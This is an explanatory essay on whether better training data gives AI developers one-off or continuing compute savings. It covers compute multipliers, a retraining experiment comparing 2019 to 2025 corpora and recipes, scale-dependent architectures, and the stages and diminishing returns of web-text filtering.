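# Are gains from better training data one-off or a continuing source of AI progress?

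## What does it mean to say that better data makes training cheaper?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one by adjusting its parameters, which are billions or trillions of internal numbers, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses.

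Developers have needed less and less compute to bring a model to a given level of ability. Part of the saving comes from better model designs and training procedures, and another part, possibly the larger one, comes from better data, meaning better text and practice tasks. People who forecast AI progress often assume that the savings will continue at roughly their past pace, so it matters where the savings came from. If they came mainly from sorting good web pages from bad ones, they should run out, because the number of web pages is limited. If developers can keep making better data than what they had, the savings have no obvious end.

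### Training and the curve it follows

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. The loss on a token is about 1.39 if the model gave it a probability of 25%, and falls to 0.69 at 50%. As a rule of thumb, a pretraining run takes 6 × *N* × *D* floating-point operations (FLOP), where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens.

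In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions, or on tasks that a program can score. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task many times, and the training program makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

What makes forecasting possible at all is that the loss falls very smoothly as compute grows. Researchers usually describe the fall with a formula like

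$$L(C) = L_0 + a\,C^{-b}$$

where *C* is training compute, *L*₀ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss still above the floor. A developer can therefore train a few small models, fit the curve, and estimate how good a much larger model will be before paying for it. Scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, also rise with compute, though less tidily, since no score can pass 100%.

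Each such curve belongs to one recipe: one model design, one training procedure, one kind of data. Change the recipe and the curve moves.

### The compute multiplier

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrates this shift with round numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. On a graph with score on the vertical axis and cost on the horizontal axis, where each step to the right is a tenfold increase, the three points lie on a straight rising line. If an improvement then makes training twice as efficient, the line keeps its slope and moves a little to the left, so 40% now costs $5 million and 60% costs $50 million.

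The size of that leftward shift is the compute multiplier, the factor by which a recipe reduces the training compute needed to reach the same performance. Here it is 2. A multiplier of 3 would mean the recipe needs one third of the compute.

The same shift can also be read vertically. A developer who keeps spending $10 million gets what $20 million used to buy, which on this line raises the score from 40% to about 46%. Amodei thinks companies nearly always use the gain this way, because a smarter model is worth more to them than a cheaper one. He says every leading company regularly finds such multipliers. Most are small (about 1.2x), some are around 2x, and occasionally one is about 10x. Multipliers that do not overlap compound, so a 2x and a 1.2x together make 2.4x.

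A training run uses as much compute on a token of spam as on a token from a textbook, so removing useless tokens can produce a multiplier. As a crude example, suppose only one token in ten of some collection teaches the model anything useful. A perfect filter would remove the other nine, and the model would learn the same things with roughly a tenth of the compute. This multiplier of 10 is the most that filtering this collection could give.

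Any such multiplier depends on the test used to measure it. Developers choose data partly for its closeness to the skills they want. A corpus rich in worked mathematics may therefore greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given score on a mathematics benchmark, but barely change, or even increase, the compute needed to recall old forum posts equally well. Similarly, the essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the data companies buy surely improves results on benchmarks and in applications, but that this is different from predicting text better in general.

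The other caution concerns distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. It can produce very large multipliers. A newsletter essay from the research group Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. But that 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A developer whose largest training run used 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to match that model with less compute, but can't use it to surpass that model with another 10²⁵ FLOP. So a multiplier that a company measures on its small models may not apply to its best one.

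### Effective compute and software progress

A training run's effective compute is the amount of compute that the recipe from some reference date would have needed to perform as well. It equals the run's training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers that developers have gained since that date. For example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with a recipe five times as efficient as the reference recipe has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

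Software progress is the yearly growth in effective compute that does not come from using more compute. If developers use four times as much compute in their training runs each year and make their recipes 2.5 times more efficient, effective compute grows tenfold a year, and software progress accounts for a factor of 2.5.

Forecasters rely heavily on this quantity. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, then converted expected improvements in algorithms into equivalent increases in compute. Her median date for artificial general intelligence, AI roughly as capable as people across the board, was 2050. Later models kept the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI will be so good at coding that the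 leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give it up. They base the forecast on the effective compute they assume such a system requires, so any error in the assumed growth of effective compute directly shifts the forecast date.

Much of this literature calls software progress "algorithmic progress", which is misleading. Most estimates compare the compute use and performance of models released at different times, and attribute any improvement that compute can't explain to "algorithms". That remainder includes the effects of better data, along with everything else. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a page that tracks the estimates, therefore lists data quality next to algorithms and training techniques. The newsletter essay goes further and calls the usual term "probably a bit of a misnomer", since better data may explain most of the gain.

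### Where better data comes from

"Better" can mean several things. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, distinguishes quantity, quality and coverage. Quantity means more examples like the ones a developer already has, such as another thousand school algebra problems. Quality means examples of the same skills at a higher standard, such as expert step-by-step proofs. Coverage means examples of skills that the existing data lacks, such as recordings of someone operating factory machinery.

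Developers have five main ways of getting such data:

- **Filtering:** keeping only part of a fixed pool of text, such as Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind most open pretraining datasets.
- **Rewriting:** having a model turn an existing document into another form, such as questions and answers, while keeping its content.
- **Model-written data:** having a model, the generator, write new training text from scratch.
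- **Automatically checked tasks:** giving a model problems whose answers a program, the verifier, can mark right or wrong, and training it on the results.
- **Purchased expert work:** paying skilled people to write demonstrations, grading guides and practice tasks.

Filtering is the only method that adds nothing to the pool. Rewriting adds new wording, but the facts still come from the source document. The remaining methods can in principle give a developer text or solutions that no web page contained, but they require computing or paid work.

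### One-off, recurring and shrinking gains

A one-off gain raises the compute multiplier to a new level and then adds nothing to later growth, while a recurring gain keeps raising the multiplier year after year. The two are hard to tell apart at first because a one-off gain can take years to arrive in full. Developers need years to work out how to filter the web well, for example, and the multiplier rises during that time just as it would with a recurring gain.

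Suppose that better data gives a total multiplier of 12 over six years, or about 1.5x a year if spread evenly. If everything else about the recipe improves by 2x a year, total software progress is about 3x a year. After those six years, the gains from data could stop, and software progress would drop to 2x a year. Or developers could keep finding better data at the old pace, and progress would stay at 3x. After another six years, the multiplier from data would still be 12 in the first case but would have reached 144 in the second. The first six years are identical in both cases, so a forecaster could not tell from measurements of those years, however careful, which future to expect.

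Real records are much worse than this idealised one. The estimates of yearly software progress collected in the newsletter essay have error bars running from about 1.1x to 300x, too wide to detect a fall from 3x to 2x. To tell the cases apart, we have to look at how each source of data works and what could exhaust it.

The two lines may also converge instead of staying parallel, in which case the multiplier depends on the size of the run. Filtering could plausibly cause this. Suppose a strict filter keeps the best 10 trillion tokens from a pool of 100 trillion. A run that needs 5 trillion tokens can train only on the filtered text and gets the full benefit. A run that needs 50 trillion must either go through the filtered text five times, learning less on each pass, or include text that the filter rejected. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) tested this on a small scale by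 shrinking Common Crawl and its filtered versions in proportion and then raising the compute, and concluded that with enough compute "the best data filter is no data filter".

For a forecaster a shrinking gain is worse than a one-off gain. If a filter that gave 12x on the runs of one year gives only 6x on the much larger runs of two years later, data has contributed about 0.7x a year in between, and effective compute has grown *more slowly* than training compute and the other improvements alone would suggest. (The damage has a limit, since a developer can always stop filtering and return to a multiplier of 1.)

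An advantage can also grow with scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. In experiments that the Epoch AI essay describes, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers a hypothetical case in which developers switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their runs. If the Transformer's advantage had grown tenfold by 2025, the standard way of estimating algorithmic progress would have shown steady gains of about 1.4x a year for seven years, even though developers had made only one switch.

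### The two views

On the bounded view, the large gains from data came from picking the best of what people had already written, and most of that picking is done. Forethought argues that filtering, expert demonstrations and practice tasks copied from human-built software all extract skill that already exists in people or in the things they have made: "Above human level, the reservoir is empty." A filter, for example, cannot keep better text than the pool contains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar argument about tuning training code to particular chips. Such tuning may give a 20x gain over a careless first attempt, but the gains cannot grow exponentially forever, because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip.

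The view that gains recur starts from what companies do now. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, AI has been improving mainly through more and better data, and RL is best understood as a way to make more of it. A developer spends compute generating attempts, a verifier picks out the good ones, and the model trains on those. On this account, developers can also buy data from an industry that sells billions of dollars of expert work a year, and neither source depends on the web growing.

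However, new data every year is not enough to make the gain recurring. If each year's purchases add the same amount to the multiplier, taking it from 12 to 14 and then to 16, it grows by 1.17x and then 1.14x, and the rate keeps falling. To sustain 1.5x a year, each year's new data would have to add half the multiplier's current value. The black hole essay gives a reason to doubt that it will, since it describes every skill as needing at least hundreds of experts of its own.

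Forethought accepts the bounded view's premise but still leans toward the recurring view. It analyzes a future in which AI systems do the AI research themselves. Past the human level, these systems would have to construct better data from scratch, by working on verifiable problems or by thinking for longer than any existing example shows. That is harder than extracting data from people, but by about the same factor at every later step. Even if each step took 50% longer than it otherwise would, progress could still speed up from one step to the next.

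## How much has better data contributed so far?

Finished models differ in their training text, design and training procedure, so measuring what the text contributed requires training new models and changing only the text. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and Jerry Han did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), using the public recipes and corpora of 2019 to 2025.

### The retraining experiment

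For each year, Patel and Han picked one openly published model recipe and one public corpus. A recipe is everything except the text, such as the model's design, the rule that adjusts its parameters and the learning rate. The recipes run from OpenAI's GPT-2 to the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2. The corpora start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They end with UltraFineWeb, whose makers drew on scrapes of the whole web and trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

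They then trained small models on combinations of the two lists, such as the GPT-2 recipe on 2025 text, at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They could not rank these models by loss because the models trained on different text, and a model predicts best the kind of text it trained on. So they used OLMES, a standard test procedure that combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. OLMES scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

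At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one gave 3.7. Over the six years, these gains average 1.51x a year for data and 1.24x for model recipes.

The gains were uneven. Two of the newer entries were steps backwards: the recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, and the Pile, a corpus that mixes web pages with books, code and academic papers. If one of the six yearly changes of corpus lost ground, the other five must have averaged more than 1.64x to reach 12x in total. Shrinking steps would support the view that the gains from data are running out, but six noisy steps, including a negative one, aren't enough to show whether they are shrinking.

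### Why the two gains do not multiply

Patel and Han estimated that changing the model recipe and the text together cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 from 2019 to 2025 (1.57⁶). Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would overstate the combined gain at 44 times.

| What changes between 2019 and 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.51x | 12.0x |
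| Model recipe only | 1.24x | 3.7x |
| Both, if the gains multiplied | 1.9x | 44x |
| Both, as estimated | 1.57x | 15x |

A forecaster who adds separate trends for data and model design on a logarithmic scale is multiplying the two gains, as in the third row. After six years, that forecast of effective compute would be three times too high.

The overlap also makes it harder to assign credit. If the new text comes first, it gives 12x and the new model recipe adds only another 1.25x. If the recipe comes first, it gives 3.7x and the new text adds about 4x. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for around 90% of the total gain in the first order and about half in the second, though these shares are rough because all three estimates are noisy. "Mostly data" is right about what each change does alone, but whether it describes the combined gain depends on the order of counting.

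The same ambiguity makes it unclear how fast progress would continue if data stopped improving. Better model recipes might still give 1.24x a year. But if good text already provides much of the same benefit, they could give as little as 1.04x a year, or a total of 1.25x over six years.

Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variance in OLMES scores. This is compatible with the table, because effects that add in benchmark points need not multiply in compute. Points do not convert into compute at a fixed rate. Five extra points may correspond to a doubling of compute where the curve of score against compute is steep, and to a tenfold increase where it is flat.

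### What the experiment leaves out

The models were tiny. At the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 300 million parameters on 6 billion tokens of text. A 10²⁵ FLOP run uses a million times as much compute. Even OpenWebText can supply 6 billion tokens without repetition, so the comparison almost entirely reflects the quality of the text rather than its quantity. Patel and Han think data quality might matter less for larger models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text along with the good.

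The benchmarks are also easy and in English. A filter that favours clear, educational English pages should help with such questions, but we can't infer from OLMES how much it would help a model repair a large program or answer in Thai.

A more basic limitation is that the corpora contain no deliberately added synthetic text, purchased expert work or practice tasks. They are mostly subsets of a single web crawl, which Patel and Han treat as a finite stock: "you can only curate a fixed set of data by so much." They write that the main driver of pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data turned out to give little, though they have no active reason to expect this. The bounded view holds that past pretraining gains came largely from selecting web text better, and that nothing will replace those gains. The 12x is good evidence for the first claim but not for the second, because the experiment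 included none of the possible replacements.

Finally, a compute multiplier measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't capture design changes meant to make much larger runs possible. When developers scale up, gradients (the signals that adjust the parameters) can explode or vanish, and memory and bandwidth run out. Patel and Han think removing such obstacles was the main contribution of model research in these years. A change that keeps a run on 100,000 chips from collapsing could have a multiplier of 1 in their experiment, so the 3.7x figure probably understates what model research achieved.

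### The missing factor

A combined 1.57x a year is slow next to other estimates of software progress. Anson Ho collected several in an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter. The slower ones are around 3x a year, and others have central figures of 6x, 16x or 20x. Ho's own best guess, which also counts post-training, is about 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x, though Ho says this guess might change from day to day.

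Over six years, 10x a year compounds to a factor of a million. The 15x gain measured in the retraining experiment is about a fifth of that on a logarithmic scale. Even at 3x a year, which compounds to 729x, it would be only about two fifths. So data may explain most of that gain, but the experiment measured less than half of the progress that these estimates imply.

Ho thinks much of the rest could be data too. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, came out almost six years apart. At 10x a year, the newer recipe would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters for each token, and it has newer versions of several components, but these changes don't seem enough to explain a factor of a million.

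The best argument Ho knows of for the importance of data comes from the researcher Beren Millidge, who made it in August 2025, a year before the retraining experiment. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now use heavily processed and often synthetic text that closely targets the tasks they want a model to do. Comparing models with similar designs supports the argument. Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025, has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but is far better at mathematics and code. Microsoft's Phi models, which trained largely on synthetic textbook-like material, are also unusually capable for their size. Spending on data is also consistent with this argument. Surge AI, which sells human-made training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2025, and Ho guesses that its competitor Scale AI was in a similar position.

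This makes it plausible that data is a big part of the missing factor, but doesn't show how big. Companies spend billions of dollars on data, which shows that they value it. But the data may teach models skills they lacked, and the spending doesn't measure the compute multiplier on skills they already had. Some of the gain from synthetic text also comes from the compute of the larger model that wrote it. Ho also doubts that distilled models and synthetic data are the main cause of the extremely fast progress, because some of the studies that tried to exclude them still found it.

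### Designs that gain more at larger scale

There is an explanation for the missing factor that needs neither better data nor many new ideas. In the loss formula *L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *aC*^(−*b*), a new design may change the exponent *b* as well as the constant *a*. Suppose the old design has exponent *b*, the new one has constant *a*′ and a larger exponent *b*′, and both have the same floor. The new design matches an old run of size *C* with a smaller run *C*′, where *a*′*C*′^(−*b*′) = *aC*^(−*b*). Solving for the compute multiplier gives

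$$M(C) = \frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{a}{a'}\right)^{1/b'} C^{\,1-b/b'}$$

If the exponents are equal, *C* drops out and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If *b* is 0.7 of *b*′, the multiplier doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A single design change, such as the switch to the Transformer, can therefore look like years of steady progress.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether this happened. They first swapped components of a small Transformer one at a time and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes cut compute by less than 2x. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design, multiply to 21.7x, but all the changes together gave only 7.9x. Improvements to models thus overlap, much as model recipes and data overlapped in the retraining experiment.

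They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable training run in 2023, implies that the switch to Transformers was worth 352x. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between more parameters and more text, was worth another 3.7x, and everything else together 2.6x. These gains multiply to roughly 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. Chinchilla scaling and the switch to Transformers, the two scale-dependent changes, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

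Ho led an earlier estimate of 22,000x for the same period, 6.5 times the figure from Gundlach and colleagues, who list data selection among several possible explanations for the gap. But they ran no experiments on datasets, and they measured loss on held-out text, which would barely reflect data that improves a model's mathematics or its answers to questions. They cite a 2024 comparison in which most older web corpora were within about 3x of each other in efficiency, while a new, carefully filtered corpus was reported to give a 10x gain. If both figures are right, much of the gain from filtering came late, and little of it would fall within their period.

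The estimate for 2023 also extends the measured curves by about five orders of magnitude in compute, because the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP. A small error in the exponent would therefore change the estimate a lot.

Still, the retraining experiment can't refute the scale explanation. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of adopting that architecture, the largest of the scale-dependent changes. The other large one, Chinchilla scaling, should matter much less at 10¹⁹ FLOP than at the scales developers use. Data may well have been worth more than model design at 10¹⁹ FLOP and less at 10²⁵.

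For forecasting, the most useful lesson from Gundlach and colleagues is that the measured rate of progress depends on the design used for comparison. For example, the efficiency advantage of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary Transformers.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this distorts AI companies' own figures much less than the historical record. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, which is too short a time for training runs to grow enough to inflate the result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that so many discoveries may have favoured large scale because training runs were growing, which led researchers to find designs suited to large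 runs. If compute stopped growing, they might look for improvements of another kind.

### What frontier models add

Gains from scale-dependent designs require growing training runs, so a period when abilities rise but training compute does not helps test whether those designs are responsible. Something close to this happened in 2025. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5 because, as Epoch AI explains, it concentrated on scaling up the post-training of a smaller model. Ho notes that models in general improved that year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a likelier cause than scale-dependent designs.

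"Better data" now includes better practice tasks for reinforcement learning (RL). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3. Their pretraining loss was about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from RL. Gains from RL can come from better practice tasks, but also from a better learning rule, which counts as a better algorithm, or from more attempts, which count as more compute. Outsiders can't tell which of these improved between GPT-4o and o3.

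The timing of recent changes makes the contribution of better data harder to isolate. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, developers began to use more RL, let models reason at length before answering, and spent more compute on each answer within the same few months. Capabilities sped up at about that time on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was built on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools. One possible reason is that recent RL training has not focused on such tasks, which would fit the idea that gains follow the practice tasks companies choose.

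Pretraining progress sped up in 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of OpenAI's base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not post-trained. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that these models' loss on held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Their perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, therefore fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from the earlier slow decline that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

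Better data or bigger runs could have caused the acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. We can't tell the causes apart from the published chart, because its horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot against training FLOP. Without that, we can't even separate compute from software progress, and data is only one part of the software. Raschka also mentions the share of code in the training mix as a source of gains, and on a test made of code this alone could lower the loss.

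Publishing the compute does not isolate the contribution of data either. The coding company Magic reported its compute in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), which gives a recipe that matches the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. Magic calls this "algorithmic efficiency", but the comparison does not separate the effect of its training text from that of its model design. The saving also varies with the test. It is 48x on private code and 127x on mathematical reasoning.

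The price of using AI has a longer public record. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13x a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The cost of reaching any one level of performance falls by 75x a year at first, but by only 4.7x a year two years later.

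Ho's 10x is about the compute needed to train a model, while the 13x a year is the fall in the price customers pay to run one, so the second figure doesn't confirm the first. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper, companies serve models more efficiently, or competition removes a premium. Roodman and Bye suspect that the last of these is one reason for the rapid early drops. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of about 3x a year after limiting the comparison to open models and allowing for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of that remainder to distillation. A distilled model can be very cheap to run, but its low price doesn't show how much compute its teacher needed or whether the teacher's data had improved.

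To isolate the contribution of data at the frontier, a developer would have to repeat the retraining experiment on its own models. It would keep the design, learning algorithm and compute the same, replace last year's text and practice tasks with this year's, and count the compute used by any larger model that helped write the new material.

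## How much more can filtering web text give?

Most of the text behind the 12x data gain in the retraining experiment came from filtered web pages. The remaining gain from filtering depends on how much good text today's filters discard and how much poor text they keep.

The usual reference point is DCLM (DataComp for Language Models), a public dataset from 2024. Its makers filtered 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl down to 3.8 trillion, about 1.6%. Applying simple rules and removing duplicates left roughly 38 trillion tokens, and a quality classifier kept a tenth of those. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that, for the same amount of training, ten passes over the final tenth can beat one pass over the larger set.

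### From raw pages to training text

Common Crawl stores pages as raw HTML, so a developer must first extract the readable text and drop the menus, adverts and footers. The choice of extraction program already acts as a filter. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) compared several programs on the same 10,000 archive files. Resiliparse, which DCLM also used, produced 54.6 billion English tokens, and the stricter Trafilatura produced 35.5 billion. Small models trained on Trafilatura's output averaged 43.3% on nine benchmarks, against 40.9% for Resiliparse, but Trafilatura took seven times as long.

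Most of the best-known public datasets then keep only English, which made up about a fifth of the tokens that Resiliparse extracted.

Simple rules then reject pages that are very short or very long, contain too few letters and digits, or repeat themselves. Some pipelines also count stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), because ordinary prose contains many more of them than keyword lists do. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that, for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, such rules removed 76% of the pool and the English filter only another 2.5%. The English filter is the slowest step, so the developers ran it last, when the rules had presumably already rejected most pages in other languages. The share a stage removes therefore depends on what ran before it.

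Rules designed for ordinary prose can also discard valuable text. One common rule rejects a page if letters make up less than 80% of its characters, which removes many pages of mathematics. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset from the Chinese company Meituan. The dataset's builders dropped five of the usual rules, loosened three more, and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from the rules entirely. They kept 87% of the documents that reached this stage, whereas the usual rules would have kept 33%.

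Deduplication removes exact and near copies of documents. To find exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. To find near copies, it breaks documents into overlapping runs of words and checks how many runs two documents share. Li and colleagues added another pass for pages that follow one template but share few phrases, such as a tax calculator for each state. A small model turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program looks for lists that nearly match. Even among the most similar pairs, 37.5% of these matches were false, so Li and colleagues delete a document only if several matches together support removing it.

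Their counts show how a pool of web pages from 2013 to 2024 shrinks along the way:

| Stage | Documents left | Share of starting pool |
|---|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 184.9 billion | 100% |
| Exact copies removed | 41.4 billion | 22.4% |
| Spam and adult sites removed | 39.1 billion | 21.1% |
| Simple rules applied | 34.2 billion | 18.5% |
| Badly written pages removed by a model | 23.2 billion | 12.5% |
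| Near copies removed | 8.0 billion | 4.3% |
| Template pages and other close matches removed | 6.4 billion | 3.5% |

Deduplication accounts for most of the shrinkage. Its three passes together cut the number of documents 16-fold, while the site blocklist, the rules and the model together cut it by a factor of only 1.8. About 3.5% of the documents survive, but most of the others were removed because they were copies, not because they were low quality.

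Finally, the developer picks the best of what remains. DCLM trained a very small classifier, which uses only a page's words and word pairs, to tell examples of "good" text from ordinary web pages. The good text was instructions with answers and simple explanations from a Reddit forum. This kind of classifier is crude but fast. In a test by Gowtham and colleagues, one sorted 100 billion tokens in 30 minutes, while a language model with 110 million parameters needed over 21 hours. Li and colleagues instead sampled documents at random, giving higher odds to those that scored well on knowledge and reasoning or differed from the rest, until they had 2 trillion tokens.

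### Why there must be a ceiling

For a given training run and set of tests, some subset of the available web text is best, and no filter can do better than selecting it. As filters improve, they get closer to that subset, so the gains must level off.

This argument doesn't show how high the ceiling is, and a theory from 2022 suggested it could be very high. Ben Sorscher and colleagues studied why a model's error usually falls as a power law, so that each further improvement takes many times more data. Their explanation was that most new examples teach a model things it has already learned.

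In a toy problem, choosing examples well can make the error fall exponentially with the number of examples. Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, and each example is a random number labelled as above or below it. After 1,000 examples, the cut-off lies in a gap about 0.002 wide. If someone always picked the example nearest the middle of the remaining gap, each pick would roughly halve the gap, so nine picks would do as well as the 1,000 random examples.

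Sorscher and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple mathematical model of learning. If a developer can rank examples perfectly by how much they would teach, and keeps a smaller fraction as the pool grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. If the ranking is imperfect, the error eventually goes back to falling as a power law. In the toy problem, the judgments of someone who can only place positions to within 0.05 stop helping once the gap is narrower than that. Sorscher and colleagues also trained image classifiers, whose errors fell faster than the usual power law on several standard datasets.

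Under this theory, selecting examples doesn't raise the limit on what can be learned from a pool of data. The nine picks all come from the pool of 1,000, so they can never locate the cut-off more precisely than all 1,000 would. Perfect selection cuts the number of examples needed to reach that limit by a factor of about 100, after which it gives no further gain.

Results with web text look less dramatic so far. In tests by Li and colleagues, CuraWeb's lead over DCLM was 1.82 points when models trained on 200 billion tokens and 1.95 points at a trillion. That looks more like a constant lead than one that grows exponentially. Gowtham and colleagues found that their data's lead over DCLM widened after 30 billion tokens, but their runs stopped at 60 billion.

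The quality classifiers in common use also seem to work more simply than the theory requires, largely by favouring pages that are far from the mass of bad ones. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that models trained on classifier-selected web pages sometimes beat models trained on the good reference text itself, even when there was enough reference text to train on. If the classifiers worked by finding pages that resemble the reference text, training on the reference text should have been better. If they mainly work by avoiding bad pages, filtering should give a large gain while there is still a lot of bad text to remove and progressively less afterwards.

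### Are the steps getting smaller?

Published comparisons are hard to chain together because each team uses its own model sizes and benchmarks. But two teams trained identical 3-billion-parameter models on several public datasets, so their results at least allow a fair comparison. The table compares each dataset with the best earlier one in the same test. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu come from the company Hugging Face, and FineWeb-Edu keeps only educational pages. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC includes some pages that a model rewrote. Dolma 3 is the corpus used to train Olmo 3.

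| Test | Dataset | Year | Average score | Gain over best earlier dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowtham and colleagues: 60 billion tokens, nine benchmarks | FineWeb | 2024 | 48.83 | – |
| | DCLM | 2024 | 50.48 | +1.65 |
| | FLUX | 2026 | 51.92 | +1.44 |
| Li and colleagues: 200 billion tokens, ten benchmarks | FineWeb-Edu | 2024 | 44.26 | – |
| | DCLM | 2024 | 46.25 | +1.99 |
| | Nemotron-CC | 2024 | 45.73 | −0.52 |
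| | Dolma 3 | 2025 | 45.30 | −0.95 |
| | CuraWeb | 2026 | 48.07 | +1.82 |

The steps that succeeded are only slightly smaller than the earlier ones, but they took much longer to arrive. FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM appeared within a few months of each other in 2024. FLUX came 21 months after DCLM, and CuraWeb about two years after it. Nemotron-CC and Dolma 3 came out in between, but neither beat DCLM on the benchmarks that Li and colleagues chose.

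For one of these steps we also know the compute multiplier, which is about 1.5. A model trained on DCLM text needed 1.23 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach its final score, and one trained on FLUX text matched that score with 8.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The gain works out to about 1.27x a year over 21 months, compared with the average of 1.51x a year that Patel and Han measured for data between 2019 and 2025. The total gain of 1.5x is also much smaller than the 10x that one filtered corpus reportedly gained over older ones in 2024. This is some evidence of slowing, but only for public datasets. AI companies don't publish their filters, which could be much better than the public ones.

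Both comparisons also come from the makers of the winning dataset. About 90% of CuraWeb's average lead over DCLM comes from three of the ten benchmarks: MMLU, an exam-style test that covers dozens of school and university subjects; its harder successor, MMLU-Pro; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the CuraWeb model did 2.6 points worse than the DCLM model.

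### How much of the gain is resemblance to the tests?

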